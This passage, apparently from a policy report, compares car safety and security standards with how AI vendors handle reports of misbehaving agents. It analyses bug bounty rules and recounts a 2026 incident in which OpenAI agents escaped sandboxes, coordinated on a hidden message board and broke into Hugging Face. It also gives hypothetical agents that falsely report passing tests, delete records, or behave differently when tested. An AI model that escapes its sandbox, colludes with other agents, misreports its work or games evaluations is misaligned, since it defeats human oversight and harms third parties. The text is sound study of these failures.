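The detailed advice is weaker than the requirement. An annex to ISO 26262 describes possible points of contact during safety management, concept work, development and the period after production starts, but it is guidance only. For a braking system, the two methods themselves suggest what the teams need to exchange:

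- **Concept:** The safety team passes on its hazards and their severity, so the security team can rate the impact of an attack. The security team passes back any threat that could cause one of those hazards, or a hazard the safety team hadn't considered.
- **Development:** Both teams compare requirements before anyone fixes the design, because checking that a message is genuine takes time and a late braking command may be useless.
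- **After launch:** The security team reports newly discovered weaknesses that could affect braking, and both teams check software updates. The safety team reports failures it can't explain, which the people who examined Triton's first shutdown had no reason to do.

The two teams still do separate analyses, as they do under IEC TR 63069. Lautenbach defends this arrangement for cars, arguing that cybersecurity requires different expertise. Lautenbach and colleagues designed their security assessment method, HEAVENS, to follow the structure of ISO 26262 without becoming part of the safety process.

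### One braking system, three causes

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the car gets too close to something and the driver doesn't respond to a warning, a computer applies the brakes. A car with this system might still hit an obstacle without braking.

The wire from the lidar may have broken. This is a malfunction under ISO 26262, and HARA would have led the engineers to require that the system detect the loss of signal. The car could then warn the driver and rely on the camera.

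An attacker may instead have forged a message telling the braking computer that the road was clear. The wire, sensor and computer all worked. ISO/SAE 21434 covers this case, and the remedy is to make the computer reject messages without valid authentication.

The obstacle could also have been an overturned trailer, whose underside the perception software had never learned to recognize. The software would have received a clear picture but classified the trailer as part of the road. Checking the wiring or authenticating the messages would not have helped, since every signal was genuine. Under ISO 21448, engineers would look for other objects that the software misses, improve its training, add a different kind of sensor, or restrict the conditions in which the function operates.

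| Cause | Standard | What engineers need to establish | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor circuit | ISO 26262 | Which part failed, and whether the car noticed | Fault detection; a backup sensor |
| Forged message | ISO/SAE 21434 | How the attacker got in | Message authentication; closing the route |
| Unrecognised object | ISO 21448 | What else the software fails to recognise | Better training; another kind of sensor; tighter operating limits |

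### Combining the analyses

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used emergency braking to test a method that combines HARA and TARA. They started from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst lists the commands a controller can give, then considers what happens if the controller omits a command, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or makes it last too long or stop too soon.

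Failure to brake is the first dangerous case on their list. They also included the driver, who may not brake because the dashboard wrongly shows that the automatic system is working. But they chose the opposite failure for the full analysis, in which the car brakes on a clear road, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

Their "loss scenario tree" puts the dangerous command at the top and the components that could produce it underneath. For each component, the analyst considers accidental failure and six types of attack, including forged data and denial of service. The bottom layer shows how the failure or attack would reach the brakes.

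They scored four attacks using the point system from ISO/SAE 21434. In one, the attacker connects to the car's wifi or Bluetooth, takes over the unit that communicates with the outside world, studies its software, and forges commands to the brake controller.

| Attack | Time | Knowledge | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge commands to the brake controller | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
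| Flood the brake controller with messages | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Send false reflections to the lidar | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Blind the lidar with strong light | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

All four totals fall between 14 and 19, which means medium feasibility, or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. (The expertise score of 2 isn't one of the values on the scale, but the nearest valid score, 3, wouldn't change the result.) Li and colleagues then looked up the risk in a matrix. Apart from its upper and lower limits, the matrix amounts to

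*risk* = *controllability* + *severity* + *feasibility* − 2

They rated controllability 3 and severity 2, so the risk is 3 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 6. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* converts this to ASIL C for the safety team and level 4 out of 5 for the security team. A severity of 3, which seems defensible for a motorway collision, would have given ASIL D.

The tree is useful because both teams can see how an attack and a fault lead to the same event. The analysis also identified six conflicts between security measures, such as encryption, and requirements to reduce delays. The common rating is less convincing, because the combined formula replaces the exposure used in an ordinary HARA with the feasibility of an attack. Accidental failures still go through HARA alone, so an ASIL C for one of them doesn't mean quite the same as an ASIL C for an attack.

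The method was designed to join two teams, but it has no proper place for the unrecognised trailer, which belongs to neither. STPA allows for accidents in which no component fails, but the analyst must then choose between an attack and an accidental failure in the tree. An analyst could call the gap in perception a design flaw and send it through HARA, but ISO 26262 excludes the performance of a system that is working normally.

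Agrawal and colleagues also tried to combine the ratings, applying a merged framework to a rear-view camera. Piatek (2025) proposes a Weighted Safety Score that counts both hazards and threats, with weights for different parts of the vehicle. A single score makes problems easier to rank, but someone has to choose the weights, and a safety engineer and a security analyst may well disagree about them.

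### Criticisms of ISO/SAE 21434

Costantino and colleagues consider ISO/SAE 21434 fairly complete, but object that it specifies what companies must do but not how. It also sets no thresholds for action, so two companies could find the same risk in the same component and treat it differently. One could adopt weak protection and still produce all the required documents. They also cite research finding that the standard's three suggested methods for rating feasibility aren't interchangeable.

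The freedom is partly deliberate, because a window motor and a steering system need different solutions. Costantino and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different parts of a vehicle, which would keep some of that freedom.

In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how the standard works in practice. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Chalmers and the Swedish company Evidente, drew on industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. Carmakers had less experience with vulnerabilities and incidents, so the researchers assessed that part of the standard by comparing it with established IT security guidance.

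They mostly complain that TARA is hard to keep consistent and current. A carmaker may buy a braking system from a supplier that buys the system's computer from another company. Each company knows part of the design and may be reluctant to share its analysis because it could help an attacker. The standard is unclear about how detailed each analysis should be and how companies should update it when they learn of a new weakness. Grimm and colleagues propose a continuous process that controls who can see each analysis, coordinates the work between companies, and updates the ratings after a vulnerability or incident.

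Their criticisms of incident handling matter more for AI. ISO/SAE 21434 uses "triage" only to mean filtering out irrelevant information, whereas IT security teams also use it to mean deciding what is most urgent. The standard defines an incident as a situation "in the field", which could exclude anything that happens during development. It also lets incident handling start only as part of vulnerability handling. On this reading, a company that sees its cars braking for no reason would have to identify a weakness before it could begin incident response.

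Grimm and colleagues would separate the two processes and let either start the other. Incident handlers would first contain the damage, without waiting to learn the root cause. After closing a case, the company would investigate how the problem arose and whether its process worked well.

They also redefine an incident as a cybersecurity event that violates product cybersecurity, product safety or an organisation's cybersecurity policy. This definition doesn't require an attacker, but the event must be relevant to cybersecurity. They mention earlier work by Piątek that goes further by adding safety monitoring to cybersecurity monitoring and taking SOTIF into account.

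There is stronger evidence that the Chalmers research influenced the original standard than that it has led to corrections. SAE's 2016 guidebook included HEAVENS among its example methods, which is how HEAVENS came to influence the risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434. Lautenbach and colleagues later made 17 changes to HEAVENS, 12 of them to comply with the finished standard. They have submitted the proposals from the gap analysis to the responsible ISO committee, but the committee doesn't have to adopt them.

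### Standards for AI in cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers AI components whose outputs aren't good enough, as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it combines concerns from ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The perception software that missed the trailer would be a typical example of what it covers. Like the first version of ISO 21448, it is a publicly available specification and not yet a full standard.

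ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), an article from a testing and certification company, said that preparation had begun in autumn 2023 and that publication was unlikely before 2027. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German institute DIN, dates the start of work on part 3 to October 2024 and lists the draft under a new title, "Product development at the item level", in place of "Concept phase".

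According to a Chinese version of the article, UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), the committee intends to keep the existing software requirements, adapt them for machine learning and add guidance on training data. The new edition must also be consistent with ISO/PAS 8800 and with ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving. These plans should help engineers whose model performs badly, but they offer less guidance on what to do with a model that performs well at the wrong task.

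### Is an alignment failure a SOTIF problem?

The agent that leaked the arrears list to close an enquiry had no broken part and no attacker, and ISO wrote ISO 21448 for failures of that kind. The idea of an insufficient specification also fits, because the agent's training rewarded closed enquiries without giving enough weight to confidentiality, much as a braking specification might omit deer. If a driving model learned to brake late because its training penalised uncomfortable stops, ISO 21448 could cover the resulting danger whether or not anyone called it misalignment.

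Carmakers' most useful lesson for AI companies is that engineers can investigate a danger without first finding a fault or an attacker. Under ISO 21448, engineers who find neither have a reason to keep investigating. The standard also covers activities after a car goes on sale, when it will encounter objects that nobody tested it with. An AI developer could apply both ideas, and could restrict an agent's access as a carmaker restricts when a function may operate.

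Testing carries over less well. ISO 21448 distinguishes known hazardous situations from unknown ones, and engineers look for the unknown ones partly by driving. Suppose a test fleet covers *N* kilometres without a dangerous failure. If *p* is the chance of failure in each kilometre, and the kilometres are independent, the highest value of *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*

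A million kilometres without a failure would therefore suggest a rate below about three failures per million kilometres. This estimate holds only if the test roads resemble the roads customers use. Carmakers can get that wrong, but a hazard such as an overturned trailer doesn't behave differently when engineers are watching, as an AI model might.

A model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave differently in each. A million clean tests of such a model may support a failure-rate calculation only for further tests, and more testing of the same kind won't fix that.

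A camera that misses a trailer also has no goal, so if engineers add a radar that detects the trailer, the camera won't look for a way around the radar, as an agent pursuing a score might. The camera doesn't hide its error either, so engineers can usually replay the recording and see what it missed, whereas the property agent's log was false.

Some alignment failures don't have these features. The flattering chatbot, for example, isn't working around a defence or covering anything up. SOTIF is a good model for this kind of failure because developers can look for situations that bring out the flattery, change the training and test again, much as carmakers would with the trailer.

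TARA may be more useful for goal-directed misbehaviour than it first appears. Its points measure how difficult an action is, not why somebody would take it, so a security team could score the property agent without deciding whether it has intentions. The agent needed less than a day (0), no special expertise (0), some restricted information (3), no access beyond what it already had (0) and ordinary equipment (0). The total of 3 gives the highest feasibility rating. TARA also counts harm to privacy, whereas ISO 21448 covers hazards on the road.

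But the score measures only how easily the agent could leak the file. An alignment team would have to investigate whether its training made it likely to do so. Carmakers can look for unexpected behaviour in data from their own vehicles, but when an agent misbehaves inside a customer's systems, its developer may depend on someone outside the company to notice and report it.

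## Which reports do AI vendors' bounty programmes accept?

Bug bounties are the best-organised way for outsiders to report problems to an AI company. They have written rules, offer money, and usually promise a reply. AI companies took the idea from the software industry, where a typical report describes a security flaw in a program and leads to a patch. Most of the AI companies' rules are still written for reports of that kind.

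OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run bounties for their AI products. They pay mainly for reports of what an attacker could do, and OpenAI comes closest to paying for reports of an agent that misbehaves by itself.

### What each company pays for

OpenAI's security bounty covers weaknesses in its software. The company raised the rewards in November 2026, and the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and can pay $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses.

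Through the safety bounty it opened in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions such as bans. The rules on agents cover prompt injection and forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website. They also cover an agent that "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above", if the report shows "plausible and material harm". The announcement doesn't require these last reports to involve an attacker. Staff from both bounties sort the submissions.

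The detailed rules are narrower than the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that a problem must be open to abuse that causes material harm, be consistently reproducible, and have clear steps for fixing it. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI has paid for few safety reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six awards and an average recent payout of $250, the minimum. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust, that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the company doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

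OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for some of them privately. In July 2026, it made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions.

Google opened a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025. It pays for attacks that, among other things, change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but a prompt injection in which planted text changes somebody else's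 data would qualify because the programme pays for that result.

Google excludes alignment problems from its bounty programme. Its security managers asked people to keep reporting "jailbreaks and alignment issues", but through the feedback function inside each product.

Anthropic's public bounty pays for vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email such problems to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. The company's transparency page, updated in July 2026, gives a different email address for nearly the same list of problems.

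Anthropic also runs a *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Despite its name, the programme doesn't accept reports of an agent lying. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Microsoft publishes a separate table for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities. One entry covers inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output" from a model, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). That wording fits an attack that works every time better than a tendency that appears occasionally. Microsoft's red team wrote its taxonomy of agent failures to help people design and test agents, not to decide which reports earn a reward.

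| Programme | Pays for | Misbehaviour with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software vulnerabilities, including access beyond a user's permissions | Not covered unless it also has a security impact |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, some other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Possibly covered, if the harm is material |
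| Google AI programme | Attacks that change or leak a victim's data, steal a model or disrupt a service | Goes to in-product feedback |
| Anthropic public bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Goes to an email address |
| OpenAI and Anthropic private programmes | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Not covered |

### The rest of the industry

Most AI companies offer much less. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bounty platforms, and through search engines.

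The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 21 (8%) gave only a contact address, about 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bounty. The rules of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems. Developers of large models did best, with 48% mentioning AI problems and 8% lacking a channel. Among companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

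Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of AI problem. These are some of the larger categories:

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
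| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of problems they can describe as a loss of security, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model wrote. They sort reports by effect, but recognise only a few effects. None of the 18 categories in the full count is for deception or reward hacking. An agent acting without permission might count as an authorisation failure if the person reading the report sees it that way.

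The problems that reach the public are different. The researchers compared the policies with about 320 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and failures and limitations of the AI systems made up another 25%. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on press reports, so it probably contains too many newsworthy failures and too few that companies fixed quietly.

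A company whose rules don't mention AI may still accept a report about it. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy didn't mention AI. The study also covers policies only up to August 2025, so it leaves out Google's AI programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's current policy. It classed OpenAI among eight vendors that paid nothing for AI problems but offered another way to report them. OpenAI now pays for some AI problems in its agents.

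### Why vendors exclude model behaviour

The vendors' main reason is that there may be nothing to patch. In a 2024 copy of its security rules, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A company can confirm that it has fixed a broken permission check and pay the reporter, but if it retrains a chatbot to stop it flattering people, it still has to find out what else has changed.

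Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature. Google would usually rather limit large-scale exploitation than remove the feature.

Vendors also struggle to reproduce the problems people report. According to Brown and Jaycox's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes isn't enough, because closely related models respond differently and a problem can disappear and come back as developers adjust a model. When Google's staff fail to reproduce a problem, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens only once in a hundred tries.

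Brown and Jaycox give three more reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say who has been harmed. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case Google would have to keep paying for new ones indefinitely.

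A bounty report on a content problem may lack information that Google wants. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, argue that in-product feedback records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and train it out of the whole model. This is a good argument for using in-product feedback for tendencies that show up only across many reports. A developer can't learn much from one complaint about flattery, but 10,000 complaints with version numbers might show that flattery increased after an update.

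Other vendors give similar reasons. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors excluded AI problems because they lacked demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problems couldn't be reproduced.

The volume of reports is another constraint. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google's AI bounty is a separate programme, but a bounty for anything odd a model does would face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic already requires a working demonstration and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

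These are good reasons not to pay a bounty for each example of most bad chatbot output, but they are weaker for agents. The argument about the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, because the only person affected asked for it. But an agent's session may include the user's mailbox and customer records, and the user may have asked for nothing unusual. Some agent failures also have a specific fix, such as requiring confirmation before the agent deletes anything, even if there is no such fix for the tendency behind them.

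### Three reports

Suppose three people have evidence against an agent, and each tries every company's rulebook.

A programmer asked the agent to repair a payment program and run its 214 tests. The agent replied that all of them had passed, but the logs show that it never ran any.

An office manager asked an AI agent to finish a job that had stopped because the disk was full. The agent made room by deleting a folder of customer records.

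A researcher noticed that an AI system skipped a required safety check in about one in a hundred ordinary tasks, but never in 300 tasks that looked like an evaluation.

OpenAI's clause on other harmful actions might cover the programmer's report of the false test result if the lie led to material harm, for example because a shop installed the program and overcharged its customers. The essay on safety bounties also lists agents' "tool actions" that mislead the user among the things OpenAI rewards. But the agent misled the user by describing an action it hadn't taken, and it is hard to see how an attacker would abuse that. A reviewer who applied the detailed rules strictly would reject the report.

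Google would treat the lie as a content problem and want it reported through in-product feedback. Its 2023 criteria already excluded "misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session" (Google, 2023), which closely matches the programmer's experience. At Anthropic, the lie falls under "model content and responses", so the programmer would have to report it by email.

**The deleted records** are the best candidate for OpenAI's safety bounty, because the agent took an action, the harm is obvious, and a confirmation step would be a clear remedy. The office manager would still have to show that the deletion happens consistently and that an attacker could exploit it. That might mean inventing an attacker, such as somebody who fills the disk on purpose to make the agent start deleting. If the agent had got past a broken permission check to reach the folder, the report could go to the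 security bounty instead.

The effect matches Google's highest-paid category, which covers changes to a victim's data, but that category is for attacks. According to the essay, Google also considers other security and abuse issues at its discretion, so the manager could try reporting it.

Anthropic's answer would depend on the settings. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user approves all edits in advance, letting the agent modify any file in its working folder. If other software on the machine then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers the user responsible and doesn't count it as a vulnerability. It would probably treat a deletion in that mode the same way. If the agent had bypassed the prompt that asks for permission to run a command, the report would be in scope. But in May 2026, Anthropic was already working on a general fix for such bypasses and warned that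 it would probably close new reports as duplicates.

A researcher who reports an agent that recognises tests would have the most trouble getting paid. Skipping a check once in a hundred tasks may not have hurt anyone yet, and nobody has a short list of steps that would stop a model from distinguishing tests from real work. The problem would also be hard to reproduce. If OpenAI's staff set up a test to confirm the report, the agent may recognise the test and behave well, so a failure to reproduce the problem is what they should expect if the report is correct.

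Google names alignment issues in its instructions, so the researcher knows to use in-product feedback. That channel is best suited to reporting a single conversation, but the evidence here is the difference between two sets of conversations, which no single conversation can show. Anthropic's email address is a better fit because the researcher can attach the whole comparison.

| Report | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
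|---|---|---|---|
| False test result | Doubtful; needs material harm and, under the detailed rules, an attacker | In-product feedback, unpaid | Email, unpaid |
| Deleted records | Plausible under the clause on other harmful actions | Probably feedback; a reward is discretionary | Depends on whether the agent bypassed a permission prompt |
| Different behaviour under test | Probably rejected | In-product feedback, unpaid | Email, unpaid |

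Microsoft's severity table would be little help to any of the three, at least where it calls for an input that reliably produces the bad result.

### Unpaid and unreceived reports

A vendor that won't pay for a report may still read it and act on it, so the bounty rules alone don't show that a company ignores alignment failures. Google and Anthropic both invite reports of model behaviour, and OpenAI said in 2024 that its researchers could use reports from its model-behaviour form to improve the model. But a report may never reach the 96 companies that have no reporting channel.

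A report may also be received but never reach anyone who could investigate it. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberately provocative simplification, that software engineers receive the traditional reports and data scientists receive the ones about AI. They don't know whether this is true, and recommend finding out which departments read messages sent to AI safety addresses. The programmer's report needs to reach someone who can tell a lie from a mistake, because a support worker who reads "the agent said the tests passed, but they hadn't" might reasonably file it as a hallucination.

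Reports can also go to the wrong company. The property company whose agent leaked the arrears list had probably bought the agent from a firm that built it on another developer's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such firms forward reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they use, so that people can report the problem themselves. Longpre and colleagues propose a single form for the same purpose.

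Payment matters partly because it can come with a prompt reply and legal protection. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, but sets no deadline for replying to the emails it invites about model behaviour. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised the same legal "safe harbor" to people researching model issues as to bounty hunters, although it wouldn't pay the researchers. Other companies could offer the same protection at little cost.

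Bounties also pay people for collecting evidence, which matters much more when the behaviour rarely appears than when one screenshot is enough.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

OpenAI requires a prompt injection attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time, but it doesn't apply this threshold to every safety report. According to the essay on safety bounties, the detailed rules also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. The threshold is still useful for considering what would happen if a company applied a similar one to misbehaviour without an attacker.

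Suppose an agent deletes something important in one run out of 1,000. It would miss a 50% threshold by a factor of 500. But if customers run the agent a million times a day, the expected number of deletions is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 a day

By comparison, a prompt injection that works half the time but reaches only 200 users would meet the threshold and affect about 100 people. A rate is a poor guide to total harm unless one also knows how often the situation arises, which is why carmakers include exposure when they rate a hazard.

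A tester, by contrast, needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion that happens once in a thousand runs. The same calculation was used to work out how far carmakers should drive a test fleet. With only 100 runs, the tester's chance is less than 10%. For the once-in-a-hundred behaviour that Brown and Jaycox describe, about 300 runs would be enough.

If each run costs 20 cents, 3,000 runs would cost $600, more than twice OpenAI's minimum reward. Few outsiders would spend that on a report the company might not accept. The developer can run the same test much more easily, and may already have the evidence in its logs.

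Vendors still have a good reason to set a high threshold, because they have to check that their fixes worked, and rare failures take more runs to rule out. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row are fairly convincing evidence of a fix, because an unfixed attack would fail five times running only about 3% of the time. For the rare deletion, the vendor would need around 3,000 runs without a deletion to be about as sure. Repeating that many attempts by hand would take staff a long time, but a company that can automate the runs should find it manageable.

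The essay goes further and suggests accepting some failures that appear only once. This makes sense for a dangerous jailbreak, because an attacker may need only one success. A single failure by an agent acting alone is a reason to search the logs for others, but it is a weak basis for payment, because reporters could run an agent thousands of times and submit every accident as a separate discovery.

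The researcher's case needs a comparison as well as a count. If the agent really skipped its check in 1% of tasks regardless of setting, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 evaluation-like tasks would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

That is decent evidence that the agent behaves differently in the two settings, though it doesn't show why. The ordinary tasks may have been harder, for example. To judge the report, a triage team would have to read the whole experiment, as a journal reviewer would. Bounty staff who are used to checking whether an exploit works may not have the time or training for that.

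### Paying for misalignment

Two contests in 2025 paid for this kind of evidence. For one, the Misalignment Bounty, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 entries and rewarded nine, or about 3%.

The low share suggests that good examples are hard to produce, or that people disagree about what counts as one. For comparison, Brown and Jaycox reported that about one in six of roughly the first 140 reports on Google's generative AI products led the product team to make a change. The figures measure different things, since Palisade was choosing instructive cases and Google was repairing products, but both imply that reviewers have to read a lot to find each useful report.

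OpenAI's contest offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The suggested topics included reward hacking, deception, sabotage and awareness of being tested, so the researcher with the 300 evaluation tasks could have entered. Entrants could run the model on their own computers, so they could repeat an experiment as often as their hardware allowed.

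A contest avoids several of the vendors' objections. The judges can compare entries and reward the most informative, so they don't need a patch for each one or a rule about who reported it first. They can also give credit for a careful experiment. But a contest ends, so someone whose agent deletes customer records a month after the deadline has to report it under the ordinary bounty rules.

Vendors have considered paying for research more regularly. Brown and Jaycox wrote in 2024 that Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other problems outside its bounty programme, partly to learn how to rate them and recognise duplicates. OpenAI's 2024 rules allowed rewards for academic research on model safety in very limited cases. Such grants would suit researchers better than bounties do, because they pay for the experiment whether or not it leads to a fix.

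All of these arrangements depend on outsiders having access to the model. They can't catch an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems before release, when only the developer's staff could report it.

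## How did OpenAI handle two misalignment incidents in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing misbehaved in this way twice. One group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another took over a little-used German wiki and filled it with messages to other agents. Nobody had told either group to do so.

OpenAI handled the break-in as a security incident and admitted responsibility two days after the alert that led to its discovery. It never announced the wiki episode, which became public in September because outside researchers found it. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of the break-in almost two months before the company said anything, so the dates don't clearly show a fast response to the security failure and a slow one to the alignment failure.

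### Notes in the package service

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but agents still needed to install ordinary software. OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internally hosted service that could go online to download software packages.

The trouble began with impossible tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database it needed, wrote a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and started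 leaving their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't have to break in.

By 26 May, agents had also exploited a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information in the notes. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which team this was or how the team responded.

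The next warning went to security staff on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted them that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. They found that agents in the test were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day as the technical report, omits this alert.

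The advice probably seemed reasonable at the time. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, so a responder who found them hacking could easily have concluded that the test was working. It was stranger that the agents were cooperating, since OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

### A successful repair

Heavy activity by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account, altered settings, and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the known weakness and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

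The team handled the vulnerability quickly and competently. Within two days, it had found and closed the vulnerability, kept the evidence and told the vendor. But the rebuild also cleared the message board, which was the most visible sign that the models themselves had a problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' messages.

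The people who examined Triton's first shutdown at the Saudi petrochemical plant looked for a broken part and missed an intruder. OpenAI's responders found the intrusion, but it came from a test that they then restarted with the same models and the same unsolvable tasks. Within about a day, agents had regained internet access and found a new way to leave each other messages.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

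Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the public internet and posted them on the message board. Agents combined these with previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained further credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

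According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

OpenAI invited two people from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the rebuilt message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

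The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail the test but would produce information for the rest. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical in their reasoning and then left the board alone.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its production systems (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). It had contained the attack without knowing whose agents they were or why they had attacked. To Hugging Face, this was an ordinary outside attack, but for OpenAI it was an alignment failure with no attacker.

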